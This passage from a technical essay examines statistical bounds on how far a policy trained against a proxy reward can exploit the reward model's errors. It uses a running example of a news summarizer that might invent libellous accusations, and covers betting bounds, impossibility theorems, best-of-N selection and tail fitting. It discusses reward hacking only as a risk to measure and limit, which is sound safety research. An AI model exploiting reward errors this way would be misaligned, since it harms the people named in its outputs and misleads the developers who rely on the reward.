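Older bounds fit the same scheme. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) describes one choice of bets that gives intervals like Hoeffding's and another that gives empirical Bernstein intervals. The newest strategy comes from Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*. They derive the bets from the best possible test in an idealized Gaussian experiment, and prove that for large independent samples the interval is as narrow as the usual normal approximation. In their simulations, it was narrower than the STaR-Bets interval for every distribution once n was large enough. The interval also remains valid when observations depend on each other, provided each has the same mean given the earlier ones.

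Gaffke proposed a different bound in 2005. *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers* (2026) presents it as an algorithm, which computes an upper bound on the mean of X as follows.

1. Sort the n values of X and add the ceiling, 1, as a final value.
2. Draw n random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and sort them. They cut the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps.
3. Average the n + 1 values, using the gaps as weights.
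4. Repeat the second and third steps many times and take the 95th percentile of the averages.

This was only conjectured to be valid until Vlassis and Thomas proved it for independent observations in 2026. In *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data*, Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) show that the p-value from the test behind Gaffke's interval is never larger than that of a bettor who uses the best constant bet in hindsight. They also show that, for large samples, the interval is as narrow as the one from the normal approximation. They found that a strictly better test exists, but it does not yet lead to a generally tighter interval. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) provides Python and R software that computes the interval exactly for variables with a limited set of values, which would suit whole-number scores.

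For large λ, these methods offer limited gains. If no error in the sample came near the ceiling, every X is close to zero, and the gambler's best strategy is to bet the maximum each time. This multiplies the money by 1/(1 − c) per label, so reaching 20 units requires c ≈ 3/n. In Gaffke's method, the gap next to the ceiling also has a 95th percentile of about 3/n. Both bounds therefore include at least (3/n)·exp(λb), the same allowance for unseen errors as before. A better betting strategy cannot reduce this term, only the uncertainty from the errors in the sample.

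Gaffke's bound and the betting bound each apply to one λ, so both need a grid or a split sample. With several summaries per article, the within-article averages of exp(λe) still lie between 0 and exp(λb), so both bounds apply to these averages, with n as the number of articles. For the DKW band, keeping one summary per article is simplest.

### One sample, six bounds

The earlier sample of 10,000 summaries contains none of the invented accusations, so its errors look standard normal. Its largest error is 3.85 points, and its plug-in bound at 2 nats is 2.0. The reward model's scores go no higher than 10, so the ceiling b on the error is 20 points if the editor's scale goes down to −10 and 10 points if it stops at 0. In both cases, the accusation's error equals the ceiling.

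For the DKW band with b = 20, the limit on B(2) is lowest at λ = 0.24. The errors that stay in place contribute 1.02 to the average, and the mass moved to the ceiling contributes 0.0122 × exp(4.8) = 1.49. The upper bound on ψ is therefore ln 2.51 = 0.92, and the limit on B(2) is (2 + 0.92)/0.24, or 12.2 points.

The two-part band gives its lowest limit at λ = 0.36. The errors that stay in place contribute 1.06, the mass moved to the sample maximum contributes 0.05, and the 0.037% at the ceiling contributes 0.00037 × exp(7.2) = 0.49. The logarithm of the total is 0.475, so the limit is 2.475/0.36, or 6.9 points.

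The table gives the limits on B(2) in points, all at 95% confidence.

| Bound | Valid for | b = 10 | b = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 20 values of λ | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| DKW band | Every λ | 6.2 | 12.2 |
| Sample maximum only (Akella and colleagues) | Every λ | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 20 values of λ | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| Gaffke | 20 values of λ | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Two-part band | Every λ | 3.7 | 6.9 |

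The true values are 2.6 points for b = 10 and 4.6 for b = 20, so all six bounds are high enough to account for the accusation that the sample missed. If the trained summarizer averages 9 points from the reward model and b is 10, the two-part band guarantees a mean true value of at least 5.3. The plug-in bound would have given a minimum of 7.

There is little room for improvement. A reference policy that makes a 20-point error in 3 of every 10,000 summaries has a B(2) of 6.6 points, and about 5% of its samples contain no such errors. A method that reported much less than 6.6 for samples like this one would fail too often for that policy. The remaining gap from 4.6 comes from not knowing how rare the unseen errors are.

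### How the label count depends on the ceiling

*Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* (Li, 2026) shows that about (b²/t²)·exp(4Db/t) labels are enough to bring the plug-in bound B̂(D) within t points of B(D), ignoring constants and logarithms. This holds for any distribution of errors between −b and b. Li also proves that for every other estimator, the number of labels needed for the same guarantee grows exponentially with Db/t. Estimating an ordinary mean to within t points takes only about b²/t² labels.

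A small example shows why the number of labels needed grows exponentially with the ceiling on the error. One reference policy never makes an error, so its B(2) is zero. Another makes a 20-point error about once in 10¹⁹ outputs. A policy within 2 nats of the second can make that error 5% of the time, so the second's B(2) is 1 point. A developer would need about 10¹⁹ labels to tell the two reference policies apart. If the error were 10 points, a frequency of about one in 10¹⁰ would give the same B(2), and the developer would need only about 10¹⁰ labels. Halving the ceiling reduces the number of labels to roughly its square root, and no better statistical method could match that reduction.

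Li's formula describes this growth but is too loose to use as a bound. For b = 10, D = 2 and 10,000 labels, it gives a precision of about 9 points even without its constants.

Some analyses use the probability of the rarest possible outcome, p, in place of the ceiling. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent whose environment may differ from the one it trained in by up to D nats. When D is at least ln(1/p), the agent has to prepare for the worst possible outcome, and about 1/p samples for each state and action are necessary and sufficient. This requirement is practical for a small environment, but a language model can produce texts so improbable that 1/p is astronomically large. Li's result does not depend on p.

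Li finds a much milder requirement for the conditional value-at-risk, the mean error in the worst share α of outputs. It needs about b²/(αt²) labels, with no exponential in b/t. The conditional value-at-risk is also the largest mean error of any policy that makes no output more than 1/α times as likely as before, so a very rare error stays rare under every such policy.

A developer who draws 16 summaries and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward makes no summary more than 16 times as likely as a single draw would. With the same 10,000 labels and b = 20, the two-part band limits this policy's mean error to 2.6 points, while the limit from its KL divergence, which is at most 1.8 nats, is 6.4 points. If training can cap how much likelier any output becomes, the cap gives a stronger guarantee than a KL budget does from the same labels.

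### Making the ceiling true

A ceiling on the error has to hold for every output the reference policy could produce, so the largest error in the sample is not a valid choice. The developer needs an upper limit on the proxy reward and a lower limit on the true value. Clipping provides the upper limit by replacing any proxy reward above c with c. If the true value is never below v, no error can exceed b = c − v.

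The developer fully controls the proxy's side of this, but the same clipped score has to be used in training and in the final guarantee, which is that the mean true value is at least the mean clipped score minus the bound. Clipping lowers both the mean score and the bound. Suppose the editor's scale stops at 0 and the developer in the example clips the reward at 8 instead of 10. The ceiling falls to 8, and the two-part band's limit falls from 3.7 to at most 3.2 points. But if the trained summarizer would have scored 9 every time, its clipped score is 8, and the guaranteed value falls from 5.3 to 4.8. Clipping helps only when the scores above c add less to the trained policy's mean than they add to the bound. It also removes any incentive to produce summaries that deserve more than c.

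The floor on the true value is harder to justify. An editor's scale that stops at 0 sets a floor on the recorded values, but the true value of a libel can be far lower. If it is −500 and the editor has to record 0, the bound is valid for the recorded values but does not cover the other 500 points of harm. A lower floor covers more of the harm but raises the ceiling by the same amount. In the table, lowering the floor from 0 to −10 nearly doubles every bound except the sample-maximum one. Because the choice of v determines which harms the guarantee covers, the developer should publish it with the bound.

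### What unlabelled scores can add

A floor on the true value also allows the developer to use scores without labels. If r is the proxy reward of an output and the true value is at least v, then e ≤ r − v. Taking exponentials, averaging and taking the logarithm gives

ψ(λ) ≤ ψᵣ(λ) − λv,

where ψᵣ is the log-MGF of the proxy reward itself under the reference policy. Dividing by λ and minimizing gives B(D) ≤ Bᵣ(D) − v, where Bᵣ(D) is the highest mean proxy reward that any policy within the budget can reach. The reward model can score a billion summaries at little cost, so ψᵣ is much easier to estimate than ψ.

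The plug-in estimate becomes the largest value in the sample at a budget of ln n nats, and ln n rises only from 9.2 to 20.7 when n goes from 10,000 labels to a billion scores. For Gaussian scores, the same increase raises the largest budget with normal error bars from 2.3 nats to 5.2.

A more basic weakness is that this bound also never guarantees a mean true value above v, which the developer had already assumed to be the lowest possible value. The bound guarantees that the trained policy's mean true value is at least its mean proxy reward minus Bᵣ(D), plus v. But Bᵣ(D) is the highest mean proxy reward within the budget, so the policy's mean proxy reward cannot exceed it. The developer can use the bound to show how far the reward model might overrate outputs, but not to show that the outputs are good.

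Unlabelled scores are more useful when combined with labels. Since e ≤ r − v, the share of errors above x is at most the share of proxy rewards above x + v. The two-part band puts 0.037% of outputs at the ceiling because the labels could have missed them, but their errors cannot all be that large if very few outputs have a proxy reward near the maximum. Suppose v is 0 and a million scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The top 0.037% of rewards then start at 8.4 points. Placing the 0.037% on those rewards instead of at 10 lowers the limit on B(2) from 3.7 to about 3.4 points. The gain would be larger for a reward model whose highest possible score is far above its usual ones.

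### Assumptions in place of a ceiling

Some estimators of a mean don't need a ceiling on the variable. Median-of-means splits the labels into groups, averages exp(λe) in each group and takes the median of those averages. Catoni's estimator damps large values before averaging them. Both are accurate for variables with occasional huge values, as long as the variance has a known limit. For example, using median-of-means with 24 groups, M(λ) is at most the median plus 2s·√(24/n) with 95% confidence, where s is an upper limit on the standard deviation of exp(λe).

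The variance of exp(λe) is M(2λ) − M(λ)², so assuming an upper bound on the variance amounts to assuming one on M(2λ). This assumption is stronger than the conclusion the developer wants, because M(λ) is at most √M(2λ) by Jensen's inequality. A developer who already had a bound on M(2λ) could therefore bound M(λ) without any labels.

The developer could instead assume a limit R on the ratio M(2λ)/M(λ)². When one kind of error with frequency p dominates both averages, this ratio is about 1/p. The developer is then assuming that no dominant error is rarer than one in R, which a small sample cannot establish. The median also discards the most important evidence. If the 10,000 summaries included one accusation, it would affect only one of the 24 groups, and the median would hardly change.

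A more common assumption is that the errors are sub-Gaussian with a known constant σ, so that ψ(λ) is at most λμ + λ²σ²/2, where μ is the mean error. Kolla and colleagues use this condition and a weaker one, in which the inequality holds only for small λ, because their bounds for the conditional value-at-risk need a light tail. If the inequality holds for every λ, B(D) is at most μ + σ√(2D). The developer then needs labels only to estimate μ, which is at most the sample mean plus σ·√(2·ln(1/δ)/n) with confidence 1 − δ. For 10,000 labels with a sample mean of zero, σ = 1 and a budget of 2 nats, the limit on B(2) is 2.02 points. This is much the tightest bound in this section, but 2 of the 2.02 points come entirely from the assumed σ.

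For the reference policy that makes the accusation, with an error of 20 points, the smallest σ that satisfies the definition is about 4.2, which would give a limit of 8.3 points at 2 nats. A developer could not learn this from the sample, whose standard deviation is 1. If the errors are bounded above and below, Hoeffding's lemma guarantees that half the distance between the bounds is a valid σ. For errors between −10 and 10 points, that gives σ = 10 and a limit of 20 points at 2 nats, twice the largest possible error.

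## Why samples alone cannot rule out rare, huge errors

Every upper confidence bound in the previous section needed an error ceiling or an assumption about the tail, and no better use of the labels can remove that need. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved this for ordinary means in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. A later argument of the same kind shows how uncertain ψ(λ) and the exploitation bound remain after sampling N labels.

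### A mean whose values have no limit

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a modern statement of the theorem. Suppose a method turns n observations into an interval that contains the true mean at least 95% of the time for every distribution with a finite mean. If the observations can be arbitrarily large in both directions, then any given number has at least a 95% chance of falling in the interval, whatever distribution the data come from, so the interval's average length is infinite. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* gives the equivalent result for one-sided tests. A test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% has at most a 5% chance of detecting that the mean is too high, however high it is.

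Because exp(λe) is never negative, the argument applies only to upper limits on M(λ). Suppose a method gives an upper limit on M(λ) that holds in 95% of samples for every error distribution. Let P be the reference policy's actual error distribution, and let y be any number above its M(λ). A second policy could make an error of c points with a tiny probability ε and otherwise behave like the reference policy. We can choose a large c that makes the second policy's M(λ) exactly y.

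A sample of n labels from the second policy contains no error of c points with probability at least 1 − nε, in which case it looks exactly like a sample from the first. The method's limit must be at least y in 95% of samples from the second policy, so it must also be at least y in at least 95% − nε of samples from the first. We can make ε as small and y as large as we like, so the limit must be infinite in at least 95% of samples from the first policy.

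A hidden error does not have to be very large to change M(λ) substantially. If the errors are standard normal, M(2) is 7.4. One output in a million with an error of 7.9 points is enough to double M(2), and 99% of samples of 10,000 labels would contain no such output.

A method that always reports a finite limit can be wrong almost every time. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) restates a corollary of the theorem: if an interval is certain to have a finite end for even one distribution, its coverage comes arbitrarily close to zero for others. The usual normal approximation is an example. Suppose every error is zero, except that one output in a million has an error of 10 points. At λ = 2, the true M(λ) is 486. In 99% of samples of 10,000, every recorded error is zero, so the sample average of exp(2e) is 1, its standard error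 is zero, and the nominal 95% limit is also 1. The limit therefore holds in only 1% of samples. Its coverage approaches 95% as the developer adds labels, but only once the sample is much larger than a million, and a developer who has seen only zeros can't know that so many labels are needed.

The version that Chen restates also allows the statistician to decide when to stop sampling by looking at the data, so the theorem still applies if they keep labelling until the estimate seems to settle.

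### Planting an error in one output in N

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, found a sharper form of this argument while studying a different problem. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, and it is a KL divergence. Machine-learning researchers often estimate it with the Donsker–Varadhan inequality in the form

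KL(π‖π0) ≥ (mean of f under π) − ln(mean of exp(f) under π0),

where f is any bounded function. If f is λe, the last term is ψ(λ). A guaranteed lower bound on the divergence obtained in this way therefore needs a guaranteed upper bound on ψ(λ).

McAllester and Stratos proved a limit on how large a lower bound on KL(π‖π0) can be when it is computed from N samples of π0. If the bound fails with probability at most δ for every pair of distributions, then it is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ, even if the true divergence is hundreds of nats and π is fully known. For mutual information, a lower bound with 99% confidence is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%. For N = 10,000, that limit is about 23 nats.

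Their theorems concern lower bounds on KL divergence, entropy and mutual information, not proxy error. But the same proof works for an upper bound on ψ(λ) if, instead of mixing π0 with a small share of π, we mix the error distribution with a small chance of an error of b points, where b is any error the developer has not ruled out.

1. Let P be the reference policy's true error distribution. Define a second distribution, P′, that gives an error of b with probability 1/N and otherwise draws from P. Under P′, M(λ) is at least exp(λb)/N, so ψ(λ) is at least λb − ln N.
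2. Draw N labels from P′. The chance that none of them is a planted error is (1 − 1/N)^N. This equals 1/4 for N = 2 and rises towards 1/e, or 37%, as N grows.
3. A sample with no planted error has exactly the same distribution as a sample from P. No calculation on the labels can tell the two apart.
4. Let U(λ) be an upper bound that fails with probability at most δ for every distribution, including P′. Suppose that U(λ) is below λb − ln N in a share s of samples from P. It is then also too low in at least s/4 of samples from P′, so s/4 is at most δ.

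So, for samples from P, U(λ) is at least λb − ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ. At 95% confidence, that probability is at least 80%, or 86% using the exact value of (1 − 1/N)^N for 10,000 labels. This holds even if P never produces an error near b. For example, if the errors are standard normal, the true ψ(2) is 2. But if the developer cannot exclude an error of 20 points, a valid upper bound on ψ(2) from 10,000 labels usually has to be at least 2 × 20 − ln 10,000 ≈ 30.8.

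McAllester and Stratos also explain why their result appeared to contradict a theorem in a 2018 paper on estimating mutual information with neural networks, which concluded that the necessary sample size grows only polynomially. They traced this conclusion to a misuse of Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the range of the variable being averaged. The proof used the range of f where it needed the range of exp(f). The same mistake is easy to make with proxy error, where for errors between 0 and 20 points and λ = 2, the range of λe is 40, but the range of exp(λe) is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

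### With and without a ceiling

If the developer has no ceiling on the error, b can be arbitrarily large, and so can λb − ln N. The upper bound on ψ(λ) is then infinite for every λ, and so is the resulting limit on B(D).

With a ceiling b, the previous section's confidence-band calculation extends to every valid method, with 1/N as the share of outputs at the ceiling. Once the KL budget reaches ln N nats, the limit on B(D) is therefore at least b in most samples. Applying the argument directly to B(D) gives the same result and also covers methods that choose λ from the data or never compute ψ(λ). Under P′, at least a fraction 1/N of outputs have an error of b. A policy that produces only those outputs has a KL divergence of at most ln N from the reference, so B(D) equals b for every budget of at least ln N. For these budgets, a valid limit must therefore be at least b in at least 80% of samples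 from P, which makes it uninformative.

The plug-in bound fails in the opposite direction at the same budget, ln N nats, where it is too low. It equals the largest error in the sample, while a valid limit has to equal the largest error that could exist. For the summaries, with 10,000 labels and a 20-point ceiling, the plug-in bound is 3.85 points and the valid limit is 20.

The best known methods are already near this barrier, which we can see by planting the error slightly more often. At a frequency of 2/N, a sample of N = 10,000 misses the error 13.5% of the time. By the same four steps, a 95% limit must then equal b in at least 63% of samples from P when the budget is at least ln(N/2), or 8.5 nats. The two-part band of the previous section stops being informative at 7.9 nats, so a better method could extend the range by at most about half a nat in typical samples.

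### What a clean sample leaves open at smaller budgets

Unseen errors can still do harm when the budget is below ln N. We can calculate how common they might be and how much more common a policy could make them.

If an error does not appear in n samples, its frequency is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a limit statisticians call the rule of three. If none of 10,000 labelled summaries contains an invented accusation, the limit is 3 in 10,000. The rule holds for errors of any size, so samples can limit how often an unseen error occurs, but not how bad it is. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) uses this gap to prove the impossibility result for means, with a variable that is usually zero but takes a huge value rarely enough for n draws to miss it.

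Suppose a policy raises the frequency of the bad output from p to q and changes nothing else. When p is tiny, the earlier formula for two-valued errors gives a KL divergence of about q·ln(1/p) − h(q), where h(q) = −q·ln q − (1 − q)·ln(1 − q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. For p = 0.0003, ln(1/p) is 8.11. At q = 0.69 the divergence is 5.60 − 0.62, or about 5 nats, and at q = 0.18 it is 1.46 − 0.47, or about 1 nat. So after 10,000 clean labels, the developer cannot rule out a policy within 5 nats that makes the accusation in 69% of its summaries, or one within 1 nat that makes it in 18%.

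| Labels without the bad output | 95% limit on its frequency | Highest share at 1 nat | At 2 nats | At 5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 27% | 46% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 18% | 32% | 69% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 11% | 20% | 45% |

More labels help little, because the frequency enters the calculation only through its logarithm. Multiplying the number of labels by 1,000 reduces the share at 1 nat from 27% to 11%.

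We can also start from the share that the developer would tolerate. Solving the approximate formula for p gives

ln(1/p) = (D + h(q))/q.

Keeping the accusation below 1% of summaries at a budget of 1 nat requires ln(1/p) to be (1 + 0.056)/0.01, or 105.6, so p must be about 10⁻⁴⁶. Confirming such a frequency by sampling would take about 2 × 10⁴⁶ clean labels. These numbers are so extreme because the KL divergence is an average over the new policy's outputs. A policy that makes the accusation only 1% of the time can use almost its whole budget on that 1%, or roughly 100 nats per accusation, which is enough to multiply the accusation's frequency by exp(100), about 10⁴³.

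Samples alone can give a developer a useful guarantee against an unseen error if the policy barely moves. Keeping the upper bound on the error's frequency under the new policy below 1% requires about 18 million clean labels at a KL budget of 0.1 nats, but only about 1,900 at 0.01 nats. This guarantee limits only how often the error occurs. Limiting the mean error still requires a ceiling on the error's size.

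### Best-of-N selection beyond the size of the pool

Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses can raise the frequency of a rare error much less than an arbitrary policy with the same KL divergence could. If the accusation has a frequency of 0.03%, a developer who picks the best of 16 summaries will publish it at most 0.5% of the time, because at least one of the 16 has to contain it. The KL divergence of this procedure can be as high as 1.8 nats, and an arbitrary policy with that divergence could make the accusation 30% of the time. But selecting from enough candidates will eventually turn up errors that a smaller test could not show.

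Gui and colleagues prove a precise version of this. They rank the responses to each prompt by proxy reward, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and let Q(u) be the mean true value at rank u. V(N), the mean true value of the response chosen from N candidates, is the average of Q(u) with weight N·u^(N−1). As N grows, this weight moves towards the top of the ranking, and at N = 64 about half of it lies above the 99th percentile.

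Suppose that two reward models have the same Q except in the top share s of ranks. Their values of V(N) then differ by at most

R·(1 − (1 − s)^N) ≤ R·N·s,

where R is the distance between the highest and lowest possible true values. Gui and colleagues call this the invisible-tails lemma. Take answers that are worth 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and suppose that the two models differ only in the top 1 in 100,000 ranks. With 32 candidates, their accuracy can differ by at most 0.03 percentage points. With a million candidates, the top sliver supplies almost every selected answer, and one model could be nearly always right while the other is nearly always wrong.

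A finite pool of candidates therefore cannot establish that selection will keep helping beyond the pool's size. For any Q, any pool size K and any tolerance, Gui and colleagues construct a second curve that differs from Q only at the very top. Its V(N) stays within the tolerance for every N up to K, but eventually returns to the average value of an unselected response. Accuracy that rises up to K can therefore still fall later and lose the whole gain. Even measuring V(N) up to K without sampling noise would not rule this out at any positive tolerance.

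They also construct such a case from the scoring errors themselves. Start with a reward model whose errors are Gaussian and independent of the true value, and give each response a tiny probability c of receiving a heavy-tailed error instead. With probability (1 − c)^N, none of the N candidates receives one and the selection is unchanged, so V(N) changes by at most R·N·c. But however small c is, as N grows the heavy-tailed errors come to supply all the highest scores, and the top-ranked response is no better than a random one. Without them, V(N) would approach the best possible value. Halving c only doubles the number of candidates for which the problem stays hidden.

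Despite this result, a developer can still evaluate selection within the pool. With 256 labelled responses to each of many prompts, the developer can estimate V(N) without bias for any N up to 256, and needs no exploitation bound. The pool does not directly test a policy trained by other means, even one with the same KL divergence, because that policy may favour outputs unlike any of the 256.

### Does a finite text length solve the problem?

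If a language model's outputs have a maximum length, its proxy error has a largest value. The theorem of Bahadur and Savage assumes that the values have no limit, so it seems not to apply here.

The impossibility holds even if every possible distribution is bounded, provided no single bound applies to all of them. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024), a paper on estimating the properties of random systems by simulation, shows this with a variable that takes finitely many values. One outcome has probability τ and value v/τ, and the others are never negative, so the mean is at least v. Until that outcome occurs, the sample contains no information about v, and sampling cannot prove that no such outcome exists.

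The objection therefore works only if the developer can name a low ceiling on the error. If a libel has a true value of −500 and the proxy reward goes up to 10, the ceiling b is 510 points. After 10,000 clean labels, a policy within 1 nat could still have a mean error of 93 points from libels alone. Limiting the contribution of unseen errors to 1 point at that budget would require a ceiling of about 5.5 points. The previous section described how clipping the reward and setting a floor on the true value can provide a ceiling, and which harms the floor leaves out.

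### Don't all statistics face unseen events?

One could object that the argument above would also count against the averages that pollsters and factory inspectors report, which people rightly trust even though the samples may have missed something.

For an ordinary average, though, a ceiling on error size tightly limits the effect of unseen errors. If no error exceeds 20 points and 10,000 labels contain no bad output, then at 95% confidence, unseen errors add at most 0.0003 × 20 = 0.006 points to the reference policy's mean error. A policy within 1 nat of the reference policy can raise this to 3.6 points, about 600 times as much, and a policy within 5 nats can raise it to 14 points. The inspector's average would be just as unreliable if somebody could search the warehouse for the worst items and ship mainly those.

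*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes this problem in programs that a language model writes to imitate the rules of a game. The developer checks each program against random play. If a rule applies in a given trial with probability r, the checks miss it in all N trials with probability (1 − r)^N. A planning algorithm then uses the program to choose moves, and its search moves towards the unchecked part of the game because the program's mistakes make that part look favourable.

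The comparison with ordinary statistics holds if optimization barely changes how often unseen outputs occur. A developer who can guarantee that no output becomes more than 16 times as likely is close to the inspector's position, because the unseen errors contribute at most 16 × 0.006, or about 0.1 points.

### Would training find the rare error?

The exploitation bound covers every policy within the budget, including ones that no realistic training run would reach. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect policies reached by training to differ from the worst case. It studies policy-gradient training, which samples outputs and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. An output's influence on each update is proportional to its probability, so a very rare output has very little influence. The paper proves that if the proxy reward is wrong only on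 outputs that are improbable under the initial policy, training on the proxy and training on the true reward produce policies that remain close throughout.

This protection can be strong. Suppose each output has its own adjustable parameter, and one output of probability p has a reward A points above all the others. Under exact gradient training, the logarithm of its probability initially rises at a rate of about pA, so the output takes roughly 1/(pA) to become common. Reducing p from one in 1,000 to one in a million makes that time 1,000 times as long, but only slightly more than doubles the KL divergence needed to make the output common. Training can therefore take a very long time to reach a bad policy even when its KL divergence is small.

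For a language model, this reply depends on several further conditions. The wrongly rewarded outputs have to be improbable as a group, because training can exploit a million rare accusations as easily as one common one if they share a style. Because outputs share the network's parameters, rewarding slightly sensational summaries may also make the invented accusations more likely before training has sampled any of them. The length of the run matters too, since a run that samples 10 million summaries will produce a one-in-100,000 accusation about 100 times, whereas a sample of 10,000 labels most likely contains none. Two policies can also be close in probability and still differ greatly in mean error when a single error is 500 points.

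If the developer can establish all this, the guarantee applies only to that training procedure, not to others with the same KL budget, such as a search through a very large number of candidates.

### What smoothness or knowledge of the proxy would have to provide

The planted error in the proof is artificial, and a developer may have good reasons to think nothing like it exists. McAllester and Stratos note that their limit applies to distribution-free methods, and that bounds designed for particular distributions might avoid it. The question is how much a developer must know about the error distribution to use such a bound.

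One possibility is that similar outputs have similar errors. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) responded to the ln N limit in this way, replacing the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose we have a measure of distance between texts, and the proxy error changes by at most L points per unit of distance. Then a policy's mean error can exceed the reference policy's by at most L times the Wasserstein distance between them. This bound does not involve M(λ), and a developer would need labels only to estimate an ordinary mean.

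Such a distance is hard to find for text. Ozair and colleagues worked with images and assumed Euclidean distance. In a summary, replacing "acquitted" with "convicted" changes one word and may add 20 points of error, so L is at least 20 points per word. If training changes an average of 30 words per summary, the bound is 600 points. A distance based on meaning might give a much smaller L, but the developer would have to show that L holds for every pair of outputs, including unlabelled ones.

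Without smoothness, one could settle for a weaker guarantee. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) concludes that useful intervals for a related problem require a substantially looser definition of coverage. For proxy error, a natural way to loosen the guarantee is to exclude outputs too rare to show up in the sample. This would be reasonable for the reference policy, which produces them at most 0.03% of the time, but not for the trained policy, because at a KL divergence of 5 nats they could make up 69% of its outputs.

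A developer might instead judge from experience with similar models that invented accusations are unlikely. This is legitimate, but the labels add almost no support. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that the reference policy never makes an accusation and that it makes one in every 100,000 summaries. The probability that a sample of 10,000 summaries contains no accusations is 100% in the first case and 90% in the second. Seeing such a sample therefore raises the probability that the policy never makes an accusation from 50% to only 52.5%.

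Knowing how the proxy fails helps most when it lets the developer reduce an error's frequency to exactly zero, because then no KL budget allows the error. A filter that blocks every invented accusation would do this, if the developer counts it as part of both the reference policy and the trained policy. A filter that misses one accusation in 1,000 helps much less. It reduces the frequency from one in 100,000 to one in 100 million, but with a KL budget of 2 nats, the worst policy's rate of invented accusations falls only from about a fifth to about an eighth.

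For some tasks, a proof can replace the filter. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* contrasts sampling with formal verification, which checks a property in every state that a system can reach. If a developer can prove that every program the checker accepts meets a specification, then violations of that specification are ruled out at any budget. However, the proof covers only the properties in the specification, and no comparable specification exists for whether a news summary is fair to the people it names.

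## Extrapolating the tail with a fitted model

A developer who does not know an upper limit on the error can instead assume that the tail has a regular shape, fit a formula to the largest recorded errors, and use it to estimate how rare even larger errors are. This bound does not hold for every distribution, because a rare error of another kind can break the assumption without appearing in the labels. But the method can give a finite bound where the distribution-free bounds are infinite, and it can show that the tail is heavy.

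### Fitting the excesses over a threshold

The standard procedure is the peaks-over-threshold method.

1. Choose a threshold u that only a small share of the errors exceed.
2. Subtract u from every error above it. The differences are the excesses.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood. Under this distribution, the share of excesses larger than y is (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ), where β sets the scale and ξ the shape. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/β).
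4. Read off ξ.

A limit theorem justifies the choice of distribution. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains that the maximum of a growing sample, suitably rescaled, can converge to only three types of distribution. Power laws lead to the Fréchet type, normal errors to the Gumbel type, and variables with a maximum, such as the beta distribution, to the Weibull type. A companion theorem shows that the excesses over a rising threshold approach a generalized Pareto distribution, with ξ positive, zero or negative in these three cases respectively.

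The sign of ξ determines whether the fitted M(λ) is finite:

- **ξ above 0:** the share of errors above x falls like a power of x, namely x^(−1/ξ). M(λ) is infinite for every λ above 0, and so is the exploitation bound.
- **ξ = 0:** the excesses are exponential, and M(λ) is finite only for λ below 1/β.
- **ξ below 0:** the fitted errors stop at u + β/|ξ|, which acts as an implied ceiling. M(λ) is finite for every λ.

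When M(λ) is finite, the developer computes it as the sum of two parts. The first is the sum of exp(λx) over sampled errors x up to u, divided by the total sample size. The second is the fraction of errors above u, times exp(λu), times the average of exp(λy) under the fitted distribution, where y is the excess over u. At ξ = 0, this average is 1/(1 − λβ).

Suppose the errors on the 10,000 labelled summaries again look standard normal. A threshold of 2.05 points leaves 200 excesses, with a mean of 0.37 points. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k for k excesses, which is 0.07 when k = 200 and ξ is near zero. If the fit returns ξ = 0, the 95% interval runs from −0.14 to 0.14. The table gives the bound at 2 nats for three values of ξ in that interval, with β chosen each time to keep the same mean excess.

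| ξ | Implied ceiling (points) | Bound on B(2), no other ceiling (points) | Bound on B(2) with a known 20-point ceiling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.14 | 5.0 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 0 | None | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| 0.14 | None | Infinite | 2.90 |

The same 200 numbers are compatible with a bound of 2 points and with no bound. A one-sided 95% test would support ξ < 0 only if the estimate were below about −0.12. For normal errors, the estimate at this threshold is typically −0.11, so even this very light tail would pass the test only about half the time.

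The ceiling of 20 points in the last column avoids this difficulty, because the bound then changes smoothly as ξ passes zero. A ceiling too high to help much in a distribution-free bound can therefore be valuable when combined with a fitted tail, although the result still depends on the fit.

Even knowing that the limiting ξ is exactly zero would not settle whether M is finite. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the Gumbel class contains both normal and lognormal tails. M(λ) is finite for every λ if the errors are normal and infinite for every λ above 0 if they are lognormal. If the tail is exactly exponential, M(λ) is finite for λ below 1/β, but this does not hold for the whole class.

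Conditional value-at-risk is much less sensitive to the sign of ξ because it is finite for every ξ below 1, so financial analysts often estimate it with this method. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, note that such methods do not apply directly to the entropic risk measure, and use the Gaussian mixture described earlier instead. But a Gaussian mixture has a finite M(λ) at every λ, so choosing one means assuming a light tail before looking at the data.

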